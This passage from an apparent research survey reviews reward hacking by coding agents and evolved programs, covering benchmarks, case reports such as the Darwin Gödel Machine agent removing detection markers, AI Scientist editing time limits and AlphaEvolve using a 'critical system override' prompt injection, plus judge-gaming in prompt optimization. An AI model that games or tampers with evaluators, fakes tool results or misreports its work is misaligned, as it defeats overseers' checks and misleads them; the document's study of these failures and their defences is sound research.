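The test detects gross overfitting well, but false alarms could be a problem in ordinary use, where such overfitting should be rarer. If 10 of 1,000 checkpoints were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, the test would flag those 10 along with about 93 sound ones. Checkpoints with a smaller gap, of perhaps 3 or 4 percent, would count as sound under these definitions.

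The failures occurred mainly because the reproducers had no validation data and their prompt told them to ignore any step that used it. The token limit mattered less, since an instruction to train on the validation data takes only a few words. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a reproducer would lack the data to act on such information even if the summary could carry it. The experiment therefore shows that gains from training on the validation cases disappear when those cases are unavailable, regardless of the summary's length.

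An evaluator exploit that needs no validation data would probably pass the test. For example, the agents in *RecEvolve* raised their score by reducing the batch size, which made the scoring task easier. A summary could describe that change in a few tokens. A reproducer following the summary would make the same change, the same evaluator would reward it, and the matching scores would look like confirmation. The mathematical guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it takes the evaluator as given. A crude exploit may even be easier to compress than a good strategy with thirty carefully chosen settings.

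One sentence could also convey the FinQA lookup table by telling the reproducer to download the public repository and copy the answers. Whether that exploit survived would depend on the reproducer's internet access and the rules it had to follow, so reproduction would test the experiment's isolation more than the strategy. A person reading the summary would notice the problem immediately. Short summaries make this kind of inspection practical, but some of the compressor's summaries were strings of abbreviations that only a specialist could decipher. A small batch size would also not look suspicious to a reader who didn't know how the evaluator used it. To catch the batch-size exploit, someone would have to score the reproduced model with a different evaluator.

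## Experiments on repeated code optimization

When a coding agent repeatedly edits a program to raise its score, researchers can measure how much of the gain is real by also scoring the program on a more realistic evaluation that the agent never sees. They usually call it reward hacking if the visible score rises but the hidden score doesn't.

The meaning of a lower score on the hidden evaluation depends on how that evaluation differs from the visible one, because each kind of metric gaming takes a different check to expose. Unfinished work can also score lower on the hidden evaluation. A single hacking rate can combine all these kinds of gaming with unfinished work, and Wahi warns against comparing the gap between visible and true scores across unrelated benchmarks.

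### Hacking after 10 steps and after 100

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured how metric gaming changes as an agent keeps optimizing. The agents worked on 43 tasks from KernelBench, which involve writing faster GPU kernels (small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor). Another 10 tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests in which better algorithms earn higher scores. The experiment combined three frontier language models with five agent configurations. During a run, the agent could score its code only on a public set of evaluations, called the proxy tasks. The researchers also scored the code on a held-back set, called the real tasks.

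The hacking rate is the share of runs in which the proxy score improves but the real score does not. It was 73.8 percent for kernels and 46.8 percent for contests.

According to the abstract, hacking rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The body of the paper describes the same numbers as a gap on the kernel tasks, the share of runs that succeeded on the proxy minus the share that succeeded on the real tasks. The two measures can differ. If 80 of 100 runs improve on the proxy, 30 of those also improve on the real tasks, and 5 other runs improve only on the real tasks, the hacking rate is 50 percent but the gap is 80 − 35, or 45 points. If both measures count the same runs, the gap can't exceed the hacking rate, so a gap of 57.8 points is compatible with a kernel hacking rate of 73.8 percent.

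On either reading, the rise doesn't show that the agents became more inclined to cheat. A run with no visible gain can't count as hacking, and after 10 steps many runs may not have a visible gain yet. If half of all visible gains were false at every step, the hacking rate would still double when the share of runs with a visible gain doubled. Selection bias also grows with the number of candidates tried. Testing whether longer searches produce less trustworthy gains would require the share of visible gains that fail on the real tasks at each step.

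The hidden score in this study can expose noise fitting, specialization and exploits that work only on the proxy, but it doesn't show which one occurred. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses a similar measure for kernels, timing each one alone and then inside the training loop of a language model or an image model. Some of the kernel cases may not be gaming. If a kernel accounts for 2 percent of training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 1 percent, which timing noise can easily hide.

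In that paper, an outer search also rewrote the agent, and hacking became less common. The original agent hacked on 55 percent of 38 pairings of a kernel with a training loop, and a much later version hacked on 32 percent. The search selected agents using a different signal from the one each agent optimized, and it didn't use kernel tasks in the selection. The drop is only about twice its standard error, and the paper doesn't identify which rewrites caused it. But it is some evidence that a longer outer search doesn't necessarily increase hacking if it selects on a separate signal.

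*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* also tested retrospection, a remedy in which the agent criticizes its own gains, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the proxy score. The hacking rate fell by 17 to 19 points in some kernel settings. On the contests, it did not fall consistently, and in some settings it rose. An agent that reviews its own code may recognize an exploit, but without the real score it is unlikely to notice that a gain came from luck.

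### Programs that pass the visible tests but fail in use

The same research group later tested agents on 30 tasks that each involve building a whole program, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and reprints the earlier kernel and contest study in an appendix as a previous version of the work, so the earlier study's figures can appear under the newer title.

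The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, 59 on average, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combine the features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a single hidden query may need all three. The measure is a gap:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

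Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs. More search steps did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

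Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming because the specification already requires everything that the hidden tests check. But making features work together is harder than building them one at a time, so an unfinished program would have a gap even without gaming. Their own test of a C compiler supports this objection. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler under continuous human supervision, using a different test suite, and nobody had optimized it for *SpecBench*. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, passing 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, which its original test suite did not cover. The median gap for autonomous agents on the same task was 55 points, so unfinished work may account for only part of it.

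Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, which should help if agents fail the hidden tests only because nothing rewards them for combining features. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, and the gaps on several other tasks barely changed. They suggest that richer tests help when an agent is able to combine features but has had no signal to do so, and can widen the gap when the combined features are hard to build.

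Zhao and colleagues also read some of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. This resembles benchmark specialization, since the program handles the kind of case that the visible tests cover.

In the most extreme exploit, on the compiler task, the agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct outputs for the visible test programs and stored them in a lookup table. The lookup table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The outer search selected the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. This memorization counts as noise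 fitting, like copying training answers into a prompt, because the agent was allowed to see the visible tests.

The gap doesn't show whether the cause is the lookup table or the disconnected database features, so someone has to read the code. An exploit could also produce no gap if the same faulty code ran both sets of tests.

### Planted shortcuts and exposed answers

Other experiments give the agent a known shortcut, which makes a drop in the hidden score easier to interpret. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial prediction tasks with 50 numerical features per case. The agent repeatedly edits a prediction program and scores it on a public test set. A hidden set comes from the same process but without the shortcut.

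In the first task, each case belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and the value to predict is

learnable signal + entity offset + noise.

Each entity has a fixed offset that can't be predicted from the features. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can estimate each offset from the training cases. The offset accounts for about 40 percent of the variance, as much as the learnable signal, so using it greatly improves the public score, but the hidden set contains only new entities. In the second task, each public test case has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no legitimate method can reliably beat 50 percent accuracy.

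Two language-model judges, which also received the hidden scores, classified 57.1 percent of the runs by seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 percent on the entity task, 72.5 percent on the task with near-copies and 16.3 percent on the coin-flip task.

The judges were instructed to count ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate exploitation, so 57.1 percent is not a rate of cheating. On the first two tasks, the hidden score mainly detects benchmark specialization. A program that has learned the entity offsets would keep its advantage on new cases from the same entities, and a company forecasting orders from existing customers would want the program to use each customer's history. On the coin-flip task, a drop in the hidden score indicates that the program fitted noise or used the public test labels. The agent could open the file containing those labels, but its instructions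 allowed it to use them only through the scoring program.

The overall hacking rate fell from 70.7 percent with 100 cases to 47.9 percent with 100,000. More data should reduce fitting to noise, but it doesn't remove an entity's offset. The rate did not fall in this way on the entity task.

In half the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against relying on entity overlap, duplicates or other shortcuts specific to the benchmark. Using the offsets then clearly broke the instructions, yet the hacking rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. In a smaller test, agents also had to record whether each experiment was valid. Among runs that logged any experiments, 56.3 percent counted as hacking, compared with 55.6 percent without this step. In 59 percent of the runs that both judges called hacking, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its method in writing.

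These rates come from tasks built around a shortcut, so they don't estimate how often agents game ordinary research. In pilot runs, Prasad and colleagues had five agents improve the training of a small language model with an open-source program called autoresearch. The researchers saw no clear cheating, even after they added pressure and set unattainable targets, but they ran few of these pilots.

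Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied how agents respond to pressure for higher scores when they can easily reach the answers. They adapted 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly from Kaggle competitions, leaving the labels for the public evaluation in the agent's workspace and keeping a private evaluation hidden. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. Language models checked the code from each round for misuse of the labels and found it in 403 of 1,326 runs (30 percent) across 13 agents. (The count is 403 in the paper's abstract and results but 462 in its conclusion.) The code usually trained on the labels or copied them into the predictions.

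Chen and colleagues tested the effect of pressure by varying the tone of the user's messages for four agents on three tasks, with one run for each combination.

| Tone of the messages | Runs exploiting the labels by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 25 percent | 19.7 |
| Firm | 58 percent | 8.2 |
| Insistent | 75 percent | 4.1 |
| Abusive | 42 percent | 12.2 |

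Each row covers only 12 runs, so the lower rate under abusive messages could easily be due to chance. The difference between encouraging and insistent messages is larger, but it also needs more runs to confirm.

Explicit instructions had a much stronger effect in Chen and colleagues' study than in *BAITBENCH*. All 12 runs exploited the labels with the default prompt, 9 did when the prompt described the labels as part of a held-out test, and only 1 did when it prohibited using them for training, tuning or prediction. This prohibition covered an action that an agent can easily recognize. *BAITBENCH* already banned direct use of the test labels in all its runs, and its extra rule required the agent to judge whether a gain would carry over to other data. Rules may work better when the agent can easily tell whether it is breaking them.

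Using the public labels this way is evaluator tampering, although the default prompt mentioned the labels and did not forbid their use. The code review identifies the tampering, whereas a drop on the private evaluation alone could also come from noise fitting. In a preliminary experiment with 200 public and 200 private cases, all ten runs reached 100 percent public accuracy while private accuracy stayed near 81 percent. That gap is too large for ordinary sampling error, but it does not show how the agents produced it.

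### Changing or misleading the measurement

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured tampering with the scoring code. Their agents edited small machine-learning projects that contained the script for computing the final score. The researchers recorded changes to the script, logged which files the training code opened, and compared the reported score with a reference score. Because both scores used the same test data, a difference between them can reveal a changed evaluator, but not noise fitting or specialization.

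In ordinary runs, where the prompt asked for a better score and did not suggest cheating, agents tried to change the evaluation in about half the cases. None of this tampering succeeded when an untouched copy of the evaluation script outside the workspace computed the score. The design guarantees this result, since agents could still edit their own copy but the edits no longer affected the score, so it doesn't show that they stopped trying.

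The figure of one half is hard to generalize. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the main evaluation script as an attempt, whatever its purpose. They used two small, older language models and found the same rate for both. Each model ran equally often in two agent setups, so the models may have edited the script almost every time in one setup and almost never in the other.

Atinafu and Cohen also wrote attack programs to test the protections. The attacks could still read test data during training when only the scoring code was protected, and they could still change the score when only access to the test data was blocked. Using both protections stopped both. In the ordinary runs, protecting the scoring code increased the median running time by about 25 to 31 percent. The logs showed no ordinary agent reading test data during training, but they can miss files opened by a separate process.

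An agent can also distort a measurement without changing the scoring code. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), an agent has two hours and one GPU to make a language-model server as fast as possible. One server's reported speed was 118 million tokens a second, enough to produce a long novel in about a millisecond. Judging by the run's records, the server had subverted the speed measurement. It also passed a separate, required accuracy test, with 122 correct answers out of 500 against a threshold of 121.6.

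*INFERENCEBENCH* uses different requests for the final score than for the agent's own testing. This protects against noise fitting, but an exploit of the timing method works just as well on new requests. The benchmark therefore has a language-model judge inspect each run's files and logs for forbidden behavior. The judge flagged 11 of 180 runs. People audited 50 runs and found one violation that the judge had missed and no false alarms. Some servers had made their first response appear to arrive sooner than it did, which is evaluator exploitation if the timing code stays intact.

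The benchmark also weakly tests whether more time leads to more gaming. Three models received between one and eight hours. The two stronger ones did slightly worse with four or eight hours than with two, partly because more of their runs ended with a broken or disallowed server. For the better of the two, the average speedup fell from 3.37 times the baseline at two hours to 3.24 at eight. This drop is much smaller than the standard error of about 1 at two hours, so it could be due to chance.

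Most false gains are less obvious than a speed of 118 million tokens a second. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares each kernel's measured speed with the theoretical limit of the hardware. This check caught few cases by itself. Other methods, including a search for signs of gaming in the code, caught most of the rejected attempts. Without filtering, the average reported speedup would have been up to 1.9 times as high. That figure overstates the effect of gaming, because the filters also removed working programs that used existing library functions instead of a custom kernel.

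## Case reports from evolved and self-modifying programs

Case reports describe single incidents of metric gaming, which researchers usually came across while working on something else. Unlike controlled experiments, they can't show how often gaming occurs, but they often identify the exact line of code or simulator rule that produced a false gain. The oldest cases come from evolutionary search, where random mutation proposes the changes.

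### Evolved programs and creatures

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Several involve GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by mutating their code and keeping the variants that do best on a set of tests. In one project, the score measured how closely a variant's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the text files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. This was evaluator tampering, but it gave the variant no advantage because its competitors got perfect scores too.

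In another project, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning variant always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In a third project, the score penalized heavy use of the processor, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Both are cases of evaluator exploitation, since the tricks would have scored well under the same tests on any new input.

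Fixing one case of evaluator exploitation can introduce another. Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. Watching the creatures revealed that they were long poles with a heavy top that fell over headfirst, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

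In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded a quick stop with little stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, because the problem was hard. The winning controllers braked with so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress. This is also evaluator exploitation, and testing on new simulated aircraft would not have exposed it.

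Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. The networks gained rewards for eating food and lost them for eating poison. The researchers looked more closely because the best networks had almost no connections and used few of their inputs. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only had to predict the opposite of its last result. This is benchmark specialization, because the strategy works on any alternating series but fails when the order is random.

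Evolution can also produce programs that behave differently during a test. Ofria studied self-copying programs, among which the fastest copiers normally take over. To prevent copying speed from increasing, the system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level at first, then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that increased their speed, so some passed the test by luck and copied quickly afterwards. Tracking each lineage's copying speed outside the test solved the problem. This evaluator exploitation looked like deliberate deception, but only random mutation and selection had produced it.

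Another case involves a learned evaluator. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber built a Doom-playing system from three parts: a network that compressed the game's images, a network that predicted what would happen next, and a small controller that chose the actions. An evolutionary search adjusted the controller, scoring it in the predictor's simulation of the game. Some controllers moved so that the simulated monsters never fired, and fireballs that had begun to form disappeared. The real game has no such loophole, so a controller that relied on it would usually fail there. This was evaluator exploitation, and the controller had unusually good access to the evaluator's weaknesses because it received the predictor's internal state as input.

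### Impossible accuracy and an extended time limit

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) searched over improvers, which are programs that ask a language model for better versions of a solution and return the highest-scoring one. The improver also worked on its own code, with GPT-4 writing the changes, and its score was the average score of the solutions it produced. In the main task, a solution had to predict the labels of bit strings after seeing examples, some of them mislabeled.

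In an early version of this experiment, the measured accuracy exceeded 1,000 percent. The scoring code compared the predictions with the correct labels, counted the matches and divided by the number of test cases. The rewritten program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, which inflated the count. For example, if 30 predictions form a column and 30 labels form a row, the software compares every prediction with every label. About half of the 900 comparisons match by chance, so dividing the 450 matches by 30 gives an accuracy of 1,500 percent. Checking the shape of the array would have prevented this evaluator exploitation.

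The search also favored programs that broke its rules. Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the language model and the scoring function, but at first they did not strictly enforce the limits. Most early programs obeyed the limits, but the search kept the ones that didn't because they scored higher. GPT-4 also often left the written limits out of its revisions, for "simplification." The extra calls may have produced better solutions, but this too is evaluator exploitation because enforcing the intended budget removes the gain.

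*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system in which language models propose research ideas, write and run experiments, and turn the results into papers. Its developers set a time limit for experiments. The paper reports that when experiments ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It lists this with accidents such as a program that kept launching new copies of itself, and links them all to the system's minimal sandboxing.

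The time limit was a condition that an experiment had to meet, so editing it resembles evaluator tampering. But the developers don't connect the edits to a higher score, so this is a borderline case of metric gaming. A timer outside the code the system could edit would have prevented this.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The system started from operations in PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. Its kernels had to pass a correctness check, and the search favored the fastest. Sakana reported that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's own versions.

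Outside users failed to reproduce the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that they had cheated the evaluation. Sakana then confirmed in a correction that the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code, which allowed kernels to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the correction in an update of February 24.

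A kernel that avoids the check can run very fast because it can skip some or all of its work. This was evaluator exploitation if the kernels only triggered a bug in the check, but evaluator tampering if they passed by reading correct results that another program had left in memory. Sakana's tests did not detect the problem before the announcement, and outsiders could find it only because they had the kernels to examine.

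### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches over coding agents that rewrite their own code. It starts with a single agent, which consists of a fixed language model and code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the search picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The search then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. The agents can't change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

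Much of the improvement in the main experiments, which ran for 80 rounds each, appears to be real. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems from real projects, the share of solved tasks rose from 20 to 50 percent. The best agent from that run also solved 28.9 percent of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark it had not been tuned on, while the starting agent solved 14.2 percent.

In a separate search on Polyglot, the score did overstate the improvement. The success rate rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used for scoring, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, the standard error is between 6 and 7 points, so selection bias could easily explain the difference. The best Polyglot agent also solved only 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, which suggests that some of its improvement was specific to Polyglot.

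The clearest case of gaming comes from a smaller experiment in which Zhang and colleagues instead searched for agents that prevented invented tool calls. When its input became very long, the agents' language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without calling the tool. In one log, it described six tests passing although it had not run any.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. The model tended to copy these markers when it imitated a tool call, so a marker in the model's own text indicated an invented call. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 1 point on each for having no invented calls in the log. It could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model, but only if the log had no invented calls. The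 final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

The search ran for 150 rounds. One lineage reached 1.67, the second-highest score, without gaming. Its agents first improved the records of tool use and then tried remedies such as deleting supposed tool results from the model's text when no tool had run. Another lineage reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. In the second, the agent removed the markers, which its instructions prohibited it from changing, and recorded tool use in a different format. The underlying problem remained, but the detector could no longer find any markers.

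Zhang and colleagues keep the code of every version, so they could trace the perfect score to this edit. A comment in the new code describes the edit as using a structured format instead of text markers, and a reviewer who didn't know how the detector worked might have approved it as routine tidying.

This was evaluator tampering, even though the detector's code stayed intact. The detector depended on markers that the agent's code wrote, so the logging code was part of the evaluator. Fresh tasks would not have exposed the change. Moving the logging outside the code the agent could edit would have removed the gain.

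The agents could not see the checking functions while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when these functions were visible, but give no counts. The perfect score shows that hiding the functions was not enough to prevent gaming. The agent could still see the markers, the instruction not to change them and the logs of its own runs.

A search that returned the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that removed the markers over one that had reduced the problem. But the second agent's score of 1.67 is also uncertain. It corresponds to full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third, so a single lucky run could make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that three tasks are sufficient because an agent that invents tool calls on one task will probably do so on others. Three tasks may be enough to detect the problem, but they are a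 weak basis for ranking agents that mostly avoid it.

### Exploited verifiers in AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, to score them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. In most cases, each program searched for an object, such as an arrangement of points, and the evaluator scored the best one it found. The researchers observed a "cheating phenomenon," in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of finding genuine solutions.

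Some flaws came from conditions that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. An evaluator that checks only finitely many points can accept a function that drops below zero between them. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, described the problem in a November 2025 blog post, preserved in a copy on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*. He found AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating" exploits in the verification code, such as degenerate solutions and approximate ones that the scoring accepted too easily.

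Georgiev and colleagues designed some scores to block such exploits. One problem asks whether a convex polygon exists in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. A numerical search can only make the distances nearly equal, which it can do trivially by squeezing corners close together. The researchers therefore divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that squeezing made the score worse. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none in which every corner had four.

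AlphaEvolve specialized to its benchmark on a tiling puzzle. The task was to cover most of an n-by-n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found methods that were optimal for perfect squares. The researchers plotted one program's results for all grid sizes and found that its performance was inconsistent when n was not a perfect square.

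In two further experiments, the evolved programs could question a language model. One was a game in which a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for each correct answer and paid 10 to ask a simple question of a low-cost model that knew the function. The researchers had told this model never to reveal the function completely. Some programs evolved to ask about the function's properties in a way that led the model to state its formula, and the best programs did the same thing, only faster. This was evaluator tampering, because the programs obtained the answers from the evaluator. The researchers stopped it by restricting the model's replies to "yes" or "no."

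The other experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions of three guards, played by low-cost language models. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. However, the models often answered these convoluted questions incorrectly, so the strategy earned only $83. Rewording the questions raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried questions that told a guard to ignore its role. One used the phrase "critical system override" with an order to answer truthfully, and it earned the full $110. The change was visible in the evolved questions and in AlphaEvolve's own explanation, which used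 the term "prompt injection," meaning text that overrides a model's instructions.

This was evaluator exploitation, but the evaluator also scored the honest strategy incorrectly. It valued a correct solution at $83 and gave the full score to one that would fail against a guard who actually lied.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends several checks against such problems. Users should keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see, and confirm that nothing outside the editable section has changed. They should reject programs that use certain functions for running or inspecting other code, and run each program twice on the same input to check that the output is identical. A running time of a few microseconds probably means the program contains stored answers. The guide also recommends testing the winning programs on held-out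 data.

These checks would have caught some of the earlier cases but not all. Held-out data would have revealed stored answers but not the overflow in Feldt's simulator. A check for changes outside the editable section would have caught the removed markers only if the logging code had been outside that section. The guide also advises fixing the random seed so that a program can't gain from a lucky rerun. Fixing the seed makes testing on held-out data more important, because the search may fit the cases that the seed generates.

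The guide also warns about how the score is calculated. If the score combines several parts, the search may raise one without improving the rest. If breaking a rule only lowers the score, the search may still favor solutions that break it. The guide suggests adjusting the weights and, if necessary, telling the model that these solutions are invalid. The unenforced budgets in Zelikman and colleagues' experiment suggest that it is safer for the evaluator to reject such solutions outright.

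### How often it happens

These reports don't include a count of the searches in which nothing went wrong. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on research mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. The 90 submissions could have come from thousands of runs or from many millions. A sequel by Dharna and colleagues presents 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. Both collections also include surprising but legitimate discoveries, so the number of anecdotes is not a count of gaming cases.

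Researchers noticed many of these exploits because the results were too good to believe, such as an accuracy above 1,000 percent or a near-perfect landing on the first attempts. An exploit that added three points to a score could easily pass for ordinary progress. Even when researchers find a problem, they often fix it and move on. Lehman and colleagues say that most such stories had spread only by word of mouth. Case reports therefore miss failures that nobody noticed or wrote up, and they overrepresent striking ones.

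Well-known incidents can also look more numerous than they are because later papers repeat them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on The AI Scientist, repeats the account of the edited time limits in nearly the same words. This appears to be the same observation, so it adds little evidence about how often such edits occur.

Some of the reports include counts. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 independent revisions of an improver, and 0.42 percent contained code that appeared to bypass the sandbox. With an explicit warning, the figure was 0.46 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates can't be used to tell how often a full search would end with a false gain, because no search selected among the revisions and bypassing a sandbox doesn't necessarily raise a score.

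The collections also can't show whether language models game their scores more than random mutation does. Dharna and colleagues cover different fields from Lehman and colleagues and leave out most tests designed to provoke misbehavior. A fair comparison would give language models and random mutation the same tasks and the same flawed evaluator, and count every run, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does for language-model agents alone.

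## Reports from pipelines scored by a language-model judge

Ordinary code can check whether a program runs or a number is correct, but it can't check whether a contract review explains a violation well. For tasks like this, developers often use a language-model judge. A search that maximizes the judge's grades may find better prompts or prompts whose outputs the judge overrates. Researchers have documented clear cases of overrating, but when they had a different judge rescore the optimized prompts' outputs, most of the gain usually remained.

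### How a judge guides a prompt search

*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a prompt optimizer called ProTeGi to questions from Swiss law exams. In each round, a language model answers 60 questions, and a judge scores the answers from 0 to 1 and comments on them. The optimizer collects the answers that scored lower than the original prompt's answers to the same questions, writes a critique of their errors, and edits the prompt to address it. The judge then scores the candidate prompts on 240 other questions, and the best one goes on to the next round. A bias in the judge can therefore affect both how the prompt is edited, through the judge's comments, and which edits are kept, through its scores.

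Other optimizers don't need known correct answers. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), the judge sees two prompts' answers to the same question and picks the better one. The search counts wins, compares promising prompts more often, and periodically writes variations of the current leader. Its success depends on the judge's accuracy. On puzzles about geometric shapes, a Llama 3.3 judge picked the correct answer only 59 percent of the time when two answers differed, and the search never did better than about the sixth-best of 20 prompts. On puzzles about tracking objects, where the judge was right 89 percent of the time, the search reached the second-best prompt.

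### Wahi's field study

Wahi ran prompt searches in production for several months in 2026 and recorded how the scores went wrong. The field study, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, covers ten test suites and about fifty rounds of prompt changes. Nine suites involve legal and commercial documents. In seven of these, code grades the pipeline's decision on each clause and its quotation of the words at fault, and a judge checks whether the explanation means the same as a human reviewer's. In the other two, a judge decides whether a free-form answer meets a written requirement. The tenth suite contains 54 code repositories with reference scores from 1 to 5.

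The study uses two related loops. The first improves the task prompt. A critic model diagnoses failed cases, an optimizer model drafts a small edit, and a third model, called the Teacher, reviews the edit before the system tries it. The evaluator in this loop includes a language-model judge. The second loop improves a language-model judge that rates the code repositories. An optimizer rewrites the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores.

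### Four false gains

In one document suite, the judge gave better grades to explanations that contained certain standard terms. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but according to Wahi, the pipeline became no more precise at finding defects. This failure, evaluator exploitation, is the only one of the four that took advantage of a judge's preferences.

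The size of that jump is uncertain. Wahi doesn't give the precision figures, and the suites that grade explanations have only 9 to 19 cases. No single number of cases in that range can produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. In a companion paper on the theory of such failures, Wahi describes the incident as evidence of exploitation, not a controlled estimate.

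A second false gain came from an early version of the judge-tuning loop, where the optimizer replaced the judge's entire grading rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the code that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average distance from the human reference scores then fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to them than the original judge's many 4s and 5s. The loop selected the placeholder prompt as the best candidate.

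This is also evaluator exploitation, but the flaw was in the code that read the ratings. Testing on new repositories would probably not have exposed it, since a constant 3 should do about as well on them. Returning an error message instead of the default rating would have exposed it. The original judge was also less accurate than a constant guess, which a developer could have learned beforehand by scoring a constant 3 as a baseline.

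In another incident, a wrong label led the optimizer to delete correct rules. The software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as acceptable whenever it did not find a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement that lacked required tax clauses therefore got the label "compliant." The pipeline correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score and made the pipeline worse at its job. The loop treated the wrong label as correct, so raising the score did not require discovering a trick. This too is evaluator exploitation, because correcting the label would remove the gain.

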